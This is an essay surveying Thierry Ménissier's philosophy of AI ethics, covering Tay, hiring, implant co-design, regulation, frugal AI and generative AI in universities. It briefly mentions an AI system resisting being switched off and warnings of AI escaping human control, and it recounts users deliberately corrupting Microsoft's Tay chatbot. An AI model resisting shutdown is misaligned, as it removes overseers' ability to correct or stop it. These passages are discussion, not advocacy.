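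The complaint about framing is the best of these. Engineers can lower speeds, improve brakes and keep cars away from schools, and a city can decide to have fewer cars. David Doat (2024) makes a similar point in *Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?* He adds that whoever programs the car has to pick a moral theory first, and a company's preference then applies to everybody on the road without democratic debate.

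The other objections are weaker. For the claim about ethicists, Ménissier cites Philippa Foot, but she invented the tram case in 1967 to compare moral duties, so she is an odd source to cite for its insignificance. The charge about culture needs qualifying because the researchers did compare countries and found regional differences, although an anthropologist would want far more than averages of clicks to understand a culture. The trolley problem is also not consequentialist in itself. Philosophers often use it against consequentialism by pointing out that many people who would divert the tram would refuse to push a man in front of it.

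Ménissier draws a better question from the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and after about a day of learning from users it was posting sexist, racist, antisemitic and conspiracist messages. Under the heading "Educate Tay!", Ménissier asks how to educate beings that are artificial, newborn, gifted at calculation and always in the company of others. He calls this a classic question of pedagogy.

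This is the closest he comes to what AI researchers call alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the aims and values that people intend. In his slides, Ménissier raises the question of Tay's education but doesn't propose a curriculum. Comparing Tay to a child draws attention to the users it learned from, some of whom had deliberately set out to corrupt it. A teacher would have checked who they were before exposing a pupil to them. But education also assumes that the pupil comes to understand the reasons for a rule, and Tay only learned which words went together. Doat adds that virtue is hard to teach to machines because it depends on the circumstances. He writes that a Nazi who deserted out of cowardice surely behaved better than one who fought bravely for his Führer. A machine that had learned to imitate courage would not distinguish the two cases.

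### More than a calculation

Besides the four fields, Ménissier uses a list of four forms of ethical reasoning that he drew up in the 2019 talk. Consequentialism means judging an act by its effects. In utilitarianism, its best-known version, this means adding up the benefits and harms to everyone. Deontology means judging an act by whether it respects a duty or rule, as in Kant. Aretaism (*arétaïsme*), or virtue ethics, is about how a person becomes better, and Ménissier illustrates it with Plato, Aristotle and Augustine. Axiologism (*axiologisme*) means judging an act by whether it conforms to a value held to be higher than others, such as God's will for the monotheistic religions, nature for Hans Jonas or the nation for Ernest Renan.

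Ménissier thinks consequentialism dominates because it suits an economy of innovation. It can handle any new product case by case, and it forbids nothing in advance. Drawing on his work on innovation, he objects that consequentialists assume people can foresee the results of their acts, when users regularly use new products in ways the designers never imagined. He also thinks ethics involves a trial (*épreuve*), a problem that people get through by finding resources they did not know they had, and that reading off the result of a calculation involves no such trial.

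A consequentialist would answer that uncertainty troubles everyone, since even a person with a strict duty not to harm others has to guess what will harm them. Consequentialism's dominance is also doubtful. According to Doat, the great majority of published recommendations on AI are deontological, because they list principles that every system should respect. He thinks both approaches attract engineers, since a computer can weigh benefits against drawbacks or draw conclusions from a list of rules. The two men may be describing different activities, since a company can publish a list of principles and still train its product to maximise a single number.

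Ménissier's remedy is to argue each case in all four ways. Axiologism is the hardest of the four to defend as a separate category, because every ethical theory needs some view of what is valuable. Doat uses only the usual three and puts religious ethics under deontology. The list of four is still useful as a checklist, because people who object to a machine on religious or ecological grounds are seldom arguing about costs.

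The French philosopher Ruwen Ogien defended a minimal ethics, in which people must not harm others and otherwise may live as they like. A maximal ethics adds duties to oneself, moral education and the pursuit of excellence. In the title of a 2023 lecture to Swiss doctoral students, Ménissier asked whether the minimal approach, which seems effective, is enough, and how anyone could make the maximal one work if it is desirable. His 2024 slides distinguish two aims beyond the minimum. The modest aim is to ensure that technologies do not prevent people from leading a moral life, and the ambitious one is to become better people through technology. Ogien's worry about paternalism applies fully to the second aim, because somebody has to decide what "better" means and build it into the device. The same slides cite Pierre Cassou-Noguès on a related concern, machines that watch over people with ever-expanding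 kindness.

Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, provides a standard between the two. In *The Decent Society* (1996) he calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. Ménissier sets this beside John Rawls's question about how to distribute goods fairly, and asks how to develop AI systems that are efficient, reliable, useful and harmless, and that do not degrade the social and human dignity of those who use them or are subject to them. Including those subject to a system matters because a welfare claimant may never use the software that assesses her. Fairness alone is also not enough, since an office could treat all its claimants equally and still humiliate them by making each one plead with a machine that cannot understand them.

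### Sorting job applicants

The Lyon talk is Ménissier's most practical use of the four ethics. He told his audience of employment professionals that, leaving aside energy and the environment, he saw no limit in principle to the automation of their work, and he hoped the idea would give them a healthy dizziness. He suspected that recruiters turn to AI partly because they want to feel secure about the decision and its consequences, though they would rather not admit it, and this wish for security is one source of the authority of machines.

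Suppose a firm uses a program to rank applications and a chatbot to hold first interviews. Under computer ethics, the programmers would have to explain the ranking and check that it does not mark down women or older applicants. Artificial ethics would apply to the chatbot, which should not insult candidates or pass itself off as human. Digital and data ethics would cover where the training data came from, how long the firm keeps a rejected application, and who else can see it. The ethics of uses would concern what the firm is trying to do when it hires someone.

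Ménissier has most to say about this last question. He sees recruitment as a symbolic institution as well as a search for skills. Paid work takes up so much of life, he argues, that hiring people and looking after their careers gives them a framework for a normal and happy existence. A firm that takes this seriously might use the program to find promising applications but have a person read the ones it rejects. The chair returned to the subject in June 2022 with a seminar that treated AI in recruitment as a problem for the ethics of uses.

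The four ethics can also conflict. To find out whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, the programmers need to know which applicants belong to it, but data ethics gives the firm good reason not to collect that information.

Ménissier proposes plural ethics committees, which would study the circumstances of each type of organisation, and public debates on the kind of society that a given AI system would promote. National or regional public bodies would host the debates, which he thinks should go beyond technical discussion among experts. He borrows Martha Nussbaum's phrase "ethical conversation" for this. He thinks this work will still be needed where AI is regulated, because the law itself needs support from ethics.

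The proposal does not address power, which is the hard part. Ménissier does not say who would appoint the committee's members or whether they could stop a purchase. Rejected applicants are in the worst position, because they have the strongest reason to complain but do not belong to the organisation. A committee of managers, engineers and a philosopher could be plural and still include nobody the program had ever rejected.

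### Designing with heart patients

*Co-design with affect stories and applied ethics for health technologies* (2024), by Davat, Martin-Juchat and Ménissier, describes their part in RealWorld4Clinic, a European project that ran from 2020 to 2022. Its partners were developing MyHeartSentinel, an implant that records heart and breathing data so that doctors can monitor people with heart failure from a distance. The three wanted to practise "ethics by co-design", a participatory approach in which the people concerned work out the principles together, whereas in "ethics by design" engineers build chosen principles into a product.

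Their method was the affect story, an interview in which patients recount their illness through the emotions, attachments and moods that went with it. The interviewers asked patients what had affected them most, which carers they trusted, and how they felt when a cardiologist suggested a defibrillator. The idea is that anyone can tell such a story, including people uneasy with medical or ethical vocabulary, and that strong feelings show what a person values.

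Four patients, three men and a woman aged 50 to 76, joined the team as unpaid partners. They met the researchers in 18 video sessions of about two hours each between March 2021 and December 2022. They also helped write the questions for interviews with 26 more patients, aged 21 to 89.

The partners cared a good deal about privacy and access to data, but few of the other patients mentioned either in the interviews. The patients worried instead about surgery, travel, sport and whether the implant would show. The researchers concluded that the decision to accept an implant depends mainly on trust in the doctor and hardly at all on weighing costs and benefits. Four people who already had cardiac devices recalled their unease at having an electronic "foreign body" inside them, which the researchers classed as an axiological concern for physical integrity.

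The most telling result concerns remote monitoring in general. Twelve of the 29 patients were in programmes where nurses called them regularly, and they thought monitoring worked. Four others strongly doubted it because nobody had ever called them, even after a cardiac arrest or several days of missing data. This is good evidence for Ménissier's insistence on studying the whole sociotechnical device, since patients who never get a call have little reason to value the sensor, even if it works perfectly.

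The patients also changed the information package they were working on for future users. The project had planned a realistic video and a website. The patients preferred two short animations, so that people who did not want to know about the surgery could skip it, and asked for group sessions where patients could talk to one another. They had "operation" changed to "procedure" because it sounded less aggressive.

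The patient partners had no say over the implant itself. Davat and colleagues acknowledge this and call the dialogue unequal. The project's managers had put ethics and co-design in separate work packages and confined co-design to communication. The start-up that will sell the implant chose the firms that made the videos, and the characters looked elderly, although the patients had wanted them ageless. Patients took no part in the final production phase, when the deadline was close. The finished package leaves out the price and whether health insurance will pay, both of which patients considered important. Nobody raised the environmental impact of the device, and the team hardly discussed what should happen when an implanted patient is dying.

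The study did not test whether patients would accept the implant, and it reports no measure of whether the package left them better informed or less anxious. Without a comparison group, it also cannot show that affect stories reveal more than ordinary interviews. The researchers recruited through two medical centres and the internet, and the head of a heart-failure network had picked out three of the four partners for their social skills. What the study does establish is that patients raised matters the engineers had missed. (Davat and Martin-Juchat carried out the investigation. Ménissier contributed to the concepts and the writing.)

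### Ethics for engineers

The same article blames part of the difficulty on the training of French engineers, who are selected for mathematics and taught to solve problems without much regard for the people involved. The chair tried to address this in Grenoble. Ménissier and Davat taught research ethics to final-year students at Phelma, an engineering school, from 2021 to 2023. Each September from 2019 to 2022, Ménissier and a doctoral student also gave a two-hour class on how ethics and computing might be related at ENSIMAG, the school of computer science and applied mathematics. In 2021, ENSIMAG students joined a round table on whether an ethical oath for computer scientists is "a bad answer to a good question".

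He taught a 12-hour course on the ethics of AI, digital technology and data to doctoral students six times. His colleagues recorded an online unit for a master's degree in AI and health. The chair's final report lists hours and dates but does not cover what the students did differently afterwards. Two hours of teaching will not close a gap that Ménissier traces to the first years of higher education, but they may help future engineers learn whom to ask.

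### Who settles a disagreement?

Doat, who says that the 2019 talk partly inspired him, divides the field differently, using the traditional levels of moral philosophy. Meta-ethics examines what "good" and "just" mean and what could justify them, normative ethics provides tests for judging acts, and applied ethics deals with particular cases. Doat argues that public money goes to norms and good practice, and almost none to asking what good a society hopes to achieve with AI. Ménissier's division does not show this gap, because it puts that question under the ethics of uses, together with every practical problem about how people use a product.

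Doat prefers a pragmatist ethics in which the people concerned investigate a situation and invent rules for it. The co-design study takes a similar approach. But he denies that machines could ever be ethical, so he would see little use for artificial ethics beyond the safe design of robots.

The communication scholar Manuel Zacklad, who spoke in the chair's health seminar in 2022, and Antoinette Rouvroy start from disputes. Their *Enjeux éthiques situés de l'IA* proposes a "situated ethics" as an alternative to incantations about "ethical AI", which critics suspect of ethics-washing. *L'éthique située de l'IA et ses controverses* applies it to systems that rank content or control access to credit, insurance, jobs and justice, and sets out six "spaces of shared controversy". Organising ethics around controversies has the advantage that opponents meet from the start, whereas Ménissier's scheme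 gives each profession its own field and somebody has to bring the professions together afterwards.

Ménissier's scheme is better at explaining why people talk past one another. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) classifies AI ethics by research question and expertise, and argues that some criticisms of it fail because they come from one kind and are aimed at another with different goals. If an engineer has made a hiring program fair by a statistical test, a philosopher's dislike of automated hiring doesn't mean the engineer has failed. They are answering different questions, and a firm needs both answers.

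The four ethics may give conflicting answers. In 2021 Ménissier called them irreducible to one another and also "perfectly complementary", but the second claim is a hope. If none of them can be translated into the others, there is no common scale on which to weigh an applicant's privacy against a check for discrimination, and using four forms of reasoning adds considerations without ranking them. Ménissier makes the problem harder in his slides on co-design, where he states that culture determines every ethical assessment and that participants must be tolerant. Tolerance helps people listen, but it doesn't give a hospital a way to decide what to do when they still disagree.

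He might reply that ethics has never had such a scale, and that a decision people have argued over is better than one produced by a formula. That is reasonable, but the outcome then depends on who has the last word, which in the implant project was the start-up. Ménissier and his co-editors had written in the introduction to their 2023 journal issue that nobody can evaluate algorithmic systems without analysing power. This also applies to the committees he recommends. In the hiring case, a committee might let an outside body hold the ethnic data and run the test, so that the firm never sees who belongs to which group. The committee could impose that solution only if the firm were obliged to accept it.

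## Public positions on regulation, frugal AI and generative AI (2021 to 2026)

Only the law can oblige a firm to obey an ethics committee, but Ménissier has been wary of how public authorities approach AI. In April 2019, 52 experts convened by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", with criteria including human oversight, transparency, robustness and non-discrimination. In his article on trust, Ménissier objects that this list mixes technical properties that make a machine reliable, such as robustness, with democratic values, such as non-discrimination. He thinks the experts were largely offering psychological reassurance and did little to clarify the notion of trust.

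The complaint about mixing is a little unfair, because the experts stated openly that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and a hospital buying a diagnostic program has good reason to want all three. The complaint about trust is stronger. A list of properties can help a buyer decide which systems to rely on, but it does not explain what people are doing when they trust a machine, or when they start giving up their own judgement. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts, was harsher and called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, arguing that only human beings can be trustworthy.

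### Debate before law

Ménissier wants the ethics of AI to be based on sustained thought about responsibility, authority and freedom, rather than limited to ad hoc regulation of uses. He therefore holds that legislators cannot regulate well until public ethical debate has clarified what is at stake. For example, a rule might require a human being to make the final decision on every benefit claim, but an official could comply by approving a program's recommendation every ten seconds. To write a better rule, legislators need some idea of what it means to be responsible for a decision.

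The weakness of this view is that debates take years, and companies release products in the meantime. A firm that dislikes regulation can readily support one more round of discussion. Law also helps clarify the issues, because people argue more precisely about consent or discrimination when a court has to rule on them.

Ménissier has taken part in this discussion mostly alongside others. In February 2023 he spoke on "the government of AI: a question of trust" at a Montreal symposium on the international regulation of AI, organised by Obvia, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI. That October, Obvia published the white paper *Ethics at the heart of AI*, which he wrote with seven others, including Marc-Antoine Dilhac and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. The paper aims to clarify the role of ethics in the age of AI and how people can apply it effectively.

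Facial recognition is a good test of the claim that debate should come first. Ménissier presents it as a challenge for the ethics of AI in a 2021 article in the philosophy journal *Klesis*. The technology also raises the difficulty about consent in his theory again. In the article on trust, he includes widespread biometric security among the future uses that require people to trust machines. But it is the police officer receiving the match who relies on the camera, while the passer-by, who has the most to lose, may not know it is there.

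The European Union's AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people and preventing a terrorist attack. Each exception reflects a judgement about how much anonymity people should give up for safety, which supports Ménissier's point that the law depends on ethics. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026.

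Ménissier does not seem to have published a study of the Act. The lawyer Sophie Guicherd did most of the chair's work on it. She gave a seminar on its ethical and legal difficulties in May 2024 and contributed to a podcast series explaining it. Ménissier joined her on a panel in Lyon in September 2023 on Europe's "singular vision" of AI for industry. He records in the chair's final report that he also moderated a round table in November 2024 on whether regulating the uses of AI is desirable and possible.

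### A ministry of AI

On 7 August 2024 Ménissier and Marius Bertolucci published an article in the newspaper *Libération* headlined "The next government must create a ministry of Artificial Intelligence". Bertolucci, a researcher at Aix-Marseille University, had written a book on how AI diminishes human beings and discussed it in the chair's seminar three weeks earlier. France had a caretaker government at the time because the July elections had produced no majority.

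There is a reasonable case for such a ministry. AI affects courts, schools, hospitals and employment, which each have their own minister. Ménissier had seen one of these departments at work, having taken part since January 2023 in the executive committee of LaborIA, a laboratory run by the labour ministry and Inria. A single minister could answer to parliament for what the state does with AI, and would provide the accountability that his account of the authority of machines badly needs.

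The next government did part of what the article proposed. In September 2024 Clara Chappaz became secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, a junior post under the minister for higher education and research. In December she moved to the economy ministry with a higher rank. There is little reason to credit the article with this, since France had appointed ministers for digital affairs for years and was about to host an international AI summit.

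In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, a committee of ministers, presented a national institute for evaluating AI and its safety. The committee called this a first in Europe, although Britain had founded an AI safety institute in 2023. The committee also promised "AI cafés" across France and wanted workers and unions to help shape regulation, so that the subject would not be left to algorithm specialists alone. It cited the novelist Georges Bernanos's attack on obedience and irresponsibility, which would fit into Ménissier's work on machines.

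Although the cafés sound like the public debates Ménissier asks for, the government had chosen its aim before the first one was held, since the document's title means "making France an AI power". A full ministry would face the same difficulty, because a minister who has to help an industry grow would struggle to tell that industry to stop.

### Frugal AI and two kinds of sobriety

Ménissier's environmental work depends heavily on two Grenoble colleagues, Denis Trystram and Romain Couillet, who sat with him on MIAI's working group on sustainable AI. In September 2022 the three published "The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg" in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, whose readers include many of the engineers who build AI systems. The paper is about the conflict between AI's growing demand for energy and the need to consume less.

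*L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial?*, which Couillet, Amblard and Trystram wrote without Ménissier, shows the size of that conflict more clearly. Its subtitle asks whether all AI research should stop immediately. The three put the digital sector's growth at 6 to 9 percent a year, with AI growing faster, and write that carbon emissions have to fall by 5 to 7 percent a year to meet the Paris climate agreement. Emissions that rise by 8 percent a year double in nine years. If a sector instead cut its emissions by 6 percent a year, they would fall by more than 40 percent over the same period. The comparison is rough, since a growing sector can switch to cleaner electricity, but the gap is too wide for small savings to close.

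Electricity use has since become the usual measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030. That is growth of almost 15 percent a year, though AI accounts for only part of the growth.

Nobody has a complete figure for AI's footprint. Trystram told CNRS News, in *The challenges of frugal AI* (2023), that digital technology is hard to assess because it is everywhere. The computer scientist Anne-Laure Ligozat points out that current calculations cover only part of the damage. A full count would include making and discarding equipment, collecting and storing data, users' own devices, water use and resource depletion. It would also include indirect effects, such as prolonging the present transport system at the expense of public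 transport, walking and cycling.

In April 2024 the French standards body AFNOR heard Ménissier while preparing a specification for frugal AI. Less than a month later, he and Trystram published "Can AI really be frugal?" in *The Conversation*. The answer depends on what "frugal" means, which was also discussed at AFNOR, according to Ligozat. An efficient system does the same job with less energy, whereas a frugal service requires its makers to reconsider the need first and use AI only where necessary.

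Ménissier draws a related distinction between two versions of sobriety (*sobriété*, French for deliberately consuming less). One is utilitarian, and the other is aretaist, concerned with becoming a better person. He presented this distinction in March 2024 to Cigref, an association of large French companies' IT departments, and in July to the French AI association. If an office wanted a program to draft its emails, a utilitarian would compare the time saved with the energy used, and would probably recommend a smaller model. An aretaist would ask whether people who have a machine write to their colleagues are becoming the kind of people they want to be, and might recommend fewer emails.

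The utilitarian version has the advantage of being auditable. Its well-known problem is the rebound effect, in which people use a cheaper service so much more that the saving disappears. A utilitarian can count the rebound too, but only after noticing it. People who have learned to want less avoid the rebound from the start, but it is hard to see how a standards body could certify moderation.

Boris Ruf (2025) raises an objection to both versions. He argues that the technology industry promotes frugal AI by encouraging businesses and individuals to use models selectively, even though suppliers are the main drivers of energy demand. Someone who uses AI in moderation still gets an AI summary if the search engine produces one by default. Ménissier's audience at Cigref was well chosen in this respect, because the IT director of a large company can refuse a product on behalf of thousands of employees.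 But the director cannot stop a supplier from building the next data centre, so that problem needs a political remedy.

### ChatGPT, doctors and catastrophic risk

The business news site Novethic interviewed Ménissier in April 2023, a little over four months after the release of ChatGPT, and used a quote from him as its headline: "With ChatGPT, we finally find ourselves facing an ethically worrying phenomenon". The word "finally" makes sense in light of his work on trust, though it is surprising from someone who had directed an AI ethics chair since 2019. He had argued that designers were turning tools into assistants and friends, and ChatGPT was a program that anyone could talk to about anything.

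In June the right-wing monthly *L'Incorrect* printed another interview, titled "Artificial intelligence, the great imposture?" The two headlines are compatible on Ménissier's theory, in which a machine gets its authority from what users believe about it. AI could be an imposture and still be worrying, because a chatbot that understood nothing could end up making people's decisions.

That spring, many researchers and executives were warning that advanced AI might escape human control or even cause human extinction. Ménissier does not seem to have published anything on such catastrophic risks, and none of his titles in the chair's final report is about them. He came closest in November 2023, when he contributed to a *Libération* article on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, which the newspaper called a victory of the "hurried" over the "cautious". The chair also invited Jérémy Perret, who holds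 a doctorate in AI, to speak in March 2023 on anticipating AI's effects beyond the immediate issues. Ménissier is concerned instead with people who willingly hand over control, a little at a time. His approach has little to offer on a system that resists being switched off, because withdrawing trust would not stop it.

Most of his later applied work concerns medicine. In September 2024 he spoke in Brest to specialists in human reproduction about the doctor's responsibility as AI advances. In 2025 he published an article on the responsibility of healthcare professionals in *Médecine de la Reproduction*, the most recent publication listed on his Cairn.info page. Fertility clinics are a hard case because some already use software that ranks embryos from images, and doctors have little experience of their own with which to challenge the ranking. A doctor who transfers the top-ranked embryo will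 rarely learn what would have become of the others.

Since 2021, French law has partly addressed this by requiring any doctor who uses a medical device based on machine learning to make sure the patient knows about it. It is harder to decide who is at fault when the doctor follows a bad ranking or overrules a good one.

He also kept speaking to the general public. The programme in MIAI's *Society Facing the Challenge of AI* (2025) lists him as the speaker for the first and last lectures of the course at Grenoble's library. The last, in June, was on whether ethics can protect society from the potential harms of AI. A chapter due out in 2025 calls the march towards AI an "organ-obstacle" of societies that are struggling to transform themselves. The term comes from the philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch and means something that both enables and hinders.

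### The conflict of intelligences

In June 2026, Ménissier lectured in Toulouse at a meeting on critical thinking, generative AI and the future of the university. In his slides, *Esprit critique et IA*, he lists "cognitive delegation" first among the present threats to teaching and learning, followed by a loss of agency that transforms social relations and a loss of sovereignty that invites foreign interference. He mentions Milgram's agentic state alongside these threats.

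Cognitive delegation means handing a mental task to a machine. People have long done this with calculators, so it is not always harmful. A student's essay is different because the teacher sets it for the thinking that goes into it, which is the part the student delegates. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured something similar in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Those with an ordinary chatbot did much better in mathematics practice, but 17 percent worse than the others in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, so the design of the tool and the task matters a great deal.

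Ménissier also speaks of the era of the "bullshit machine", after Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. This is a fair warning about fluent text that nobody has checked, but it applies less well to mathematics and programming, where developers can train models on whether an answer works.

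The lecture then turns to a much broader problem that Ménissier calls asynchrony (*asynchronie*), borrowing Hamlet's line that "the time is out of joint". He argues that nature, society and technology are no longer in harmony. The climate is changing and institutions are under strain. In his view, technology used to represent the solution to natural and social problems, but its momentum has now become part of the problem. He had already expressed this doubt about progress in his work on innovation, and here he puts the environment at the centre. His claim about the past is too simple, since the steam engine also damaged the air and the lives of the people who worked beside it. The present mismatch is real in universities, though, where changing a degree may take two years while students change their tools in a week.

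He next proposes that ethology, the study of animal behaviour, is the philosophical revolution of the age, rather than quantum physics or AI. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that every animal, even a tick, lives as a subject in its own perceived world. Ménissier concludes that all living beings draw their intelligence from the worlds they construct. Natural intelligence is therefore animal before it is human, and he extends it to plants, which many biologists would dispute. Human intelligence also has several forms, including scientific reasoning, a craftsman's feel for materials and an artist's sense of nuance.

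This makes AI look like one intelligence among many, though a peculiar one, because it is hard to say what world a language model lives in. But Ménissier also cites the philosopher Dominique Lestel's view that living things and machines form a continuum. If Lestel is right, the study of animals gives no reason to class machines apart from living things. Ménissier does not reconcile the two ideas.

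The "conflict of intelligences" in his title recalls *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), in which Kant defended the philosophy faculty's right to dispute with theology, law and medicine. Kant did not want either side to win for good, because the dispute itself served the truth. Ménissier asks whether universities should accept a similar conflict today, and links it to rebuilding judgement. On this reading, a university would have students argue with chatbots rather than ban them or treat them as neutral aids. The idea suits a scholar of Machiavelli. However, a student can only win such an argument by knowing something the machine has got wrong, and that takes the slow learning that delegating work to chatbots threatens.

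For the practical side, Ménissier turns to Nassim Nicholas Taleb's notion of antifragility, the capacity to gain from shocks, as the mythical Hydra grew new heads when it lost one. He thinks people can develop it through exercise and by preparing to take the initiative. He provisionally recommends serendipity, physical engagement, improvisation and abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for forming a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. It is doubtful that abduction is beyond machines, since a chatbot will offer ten hypotheses on request. It makes more sense as training, because a student who has had to come up with an explanation is more likely to notice when the machine's is poor. A teacher could test this by talking with each student, which is feasible in a seminar of twelve but very time-consuming in a lecture course of four hundred.
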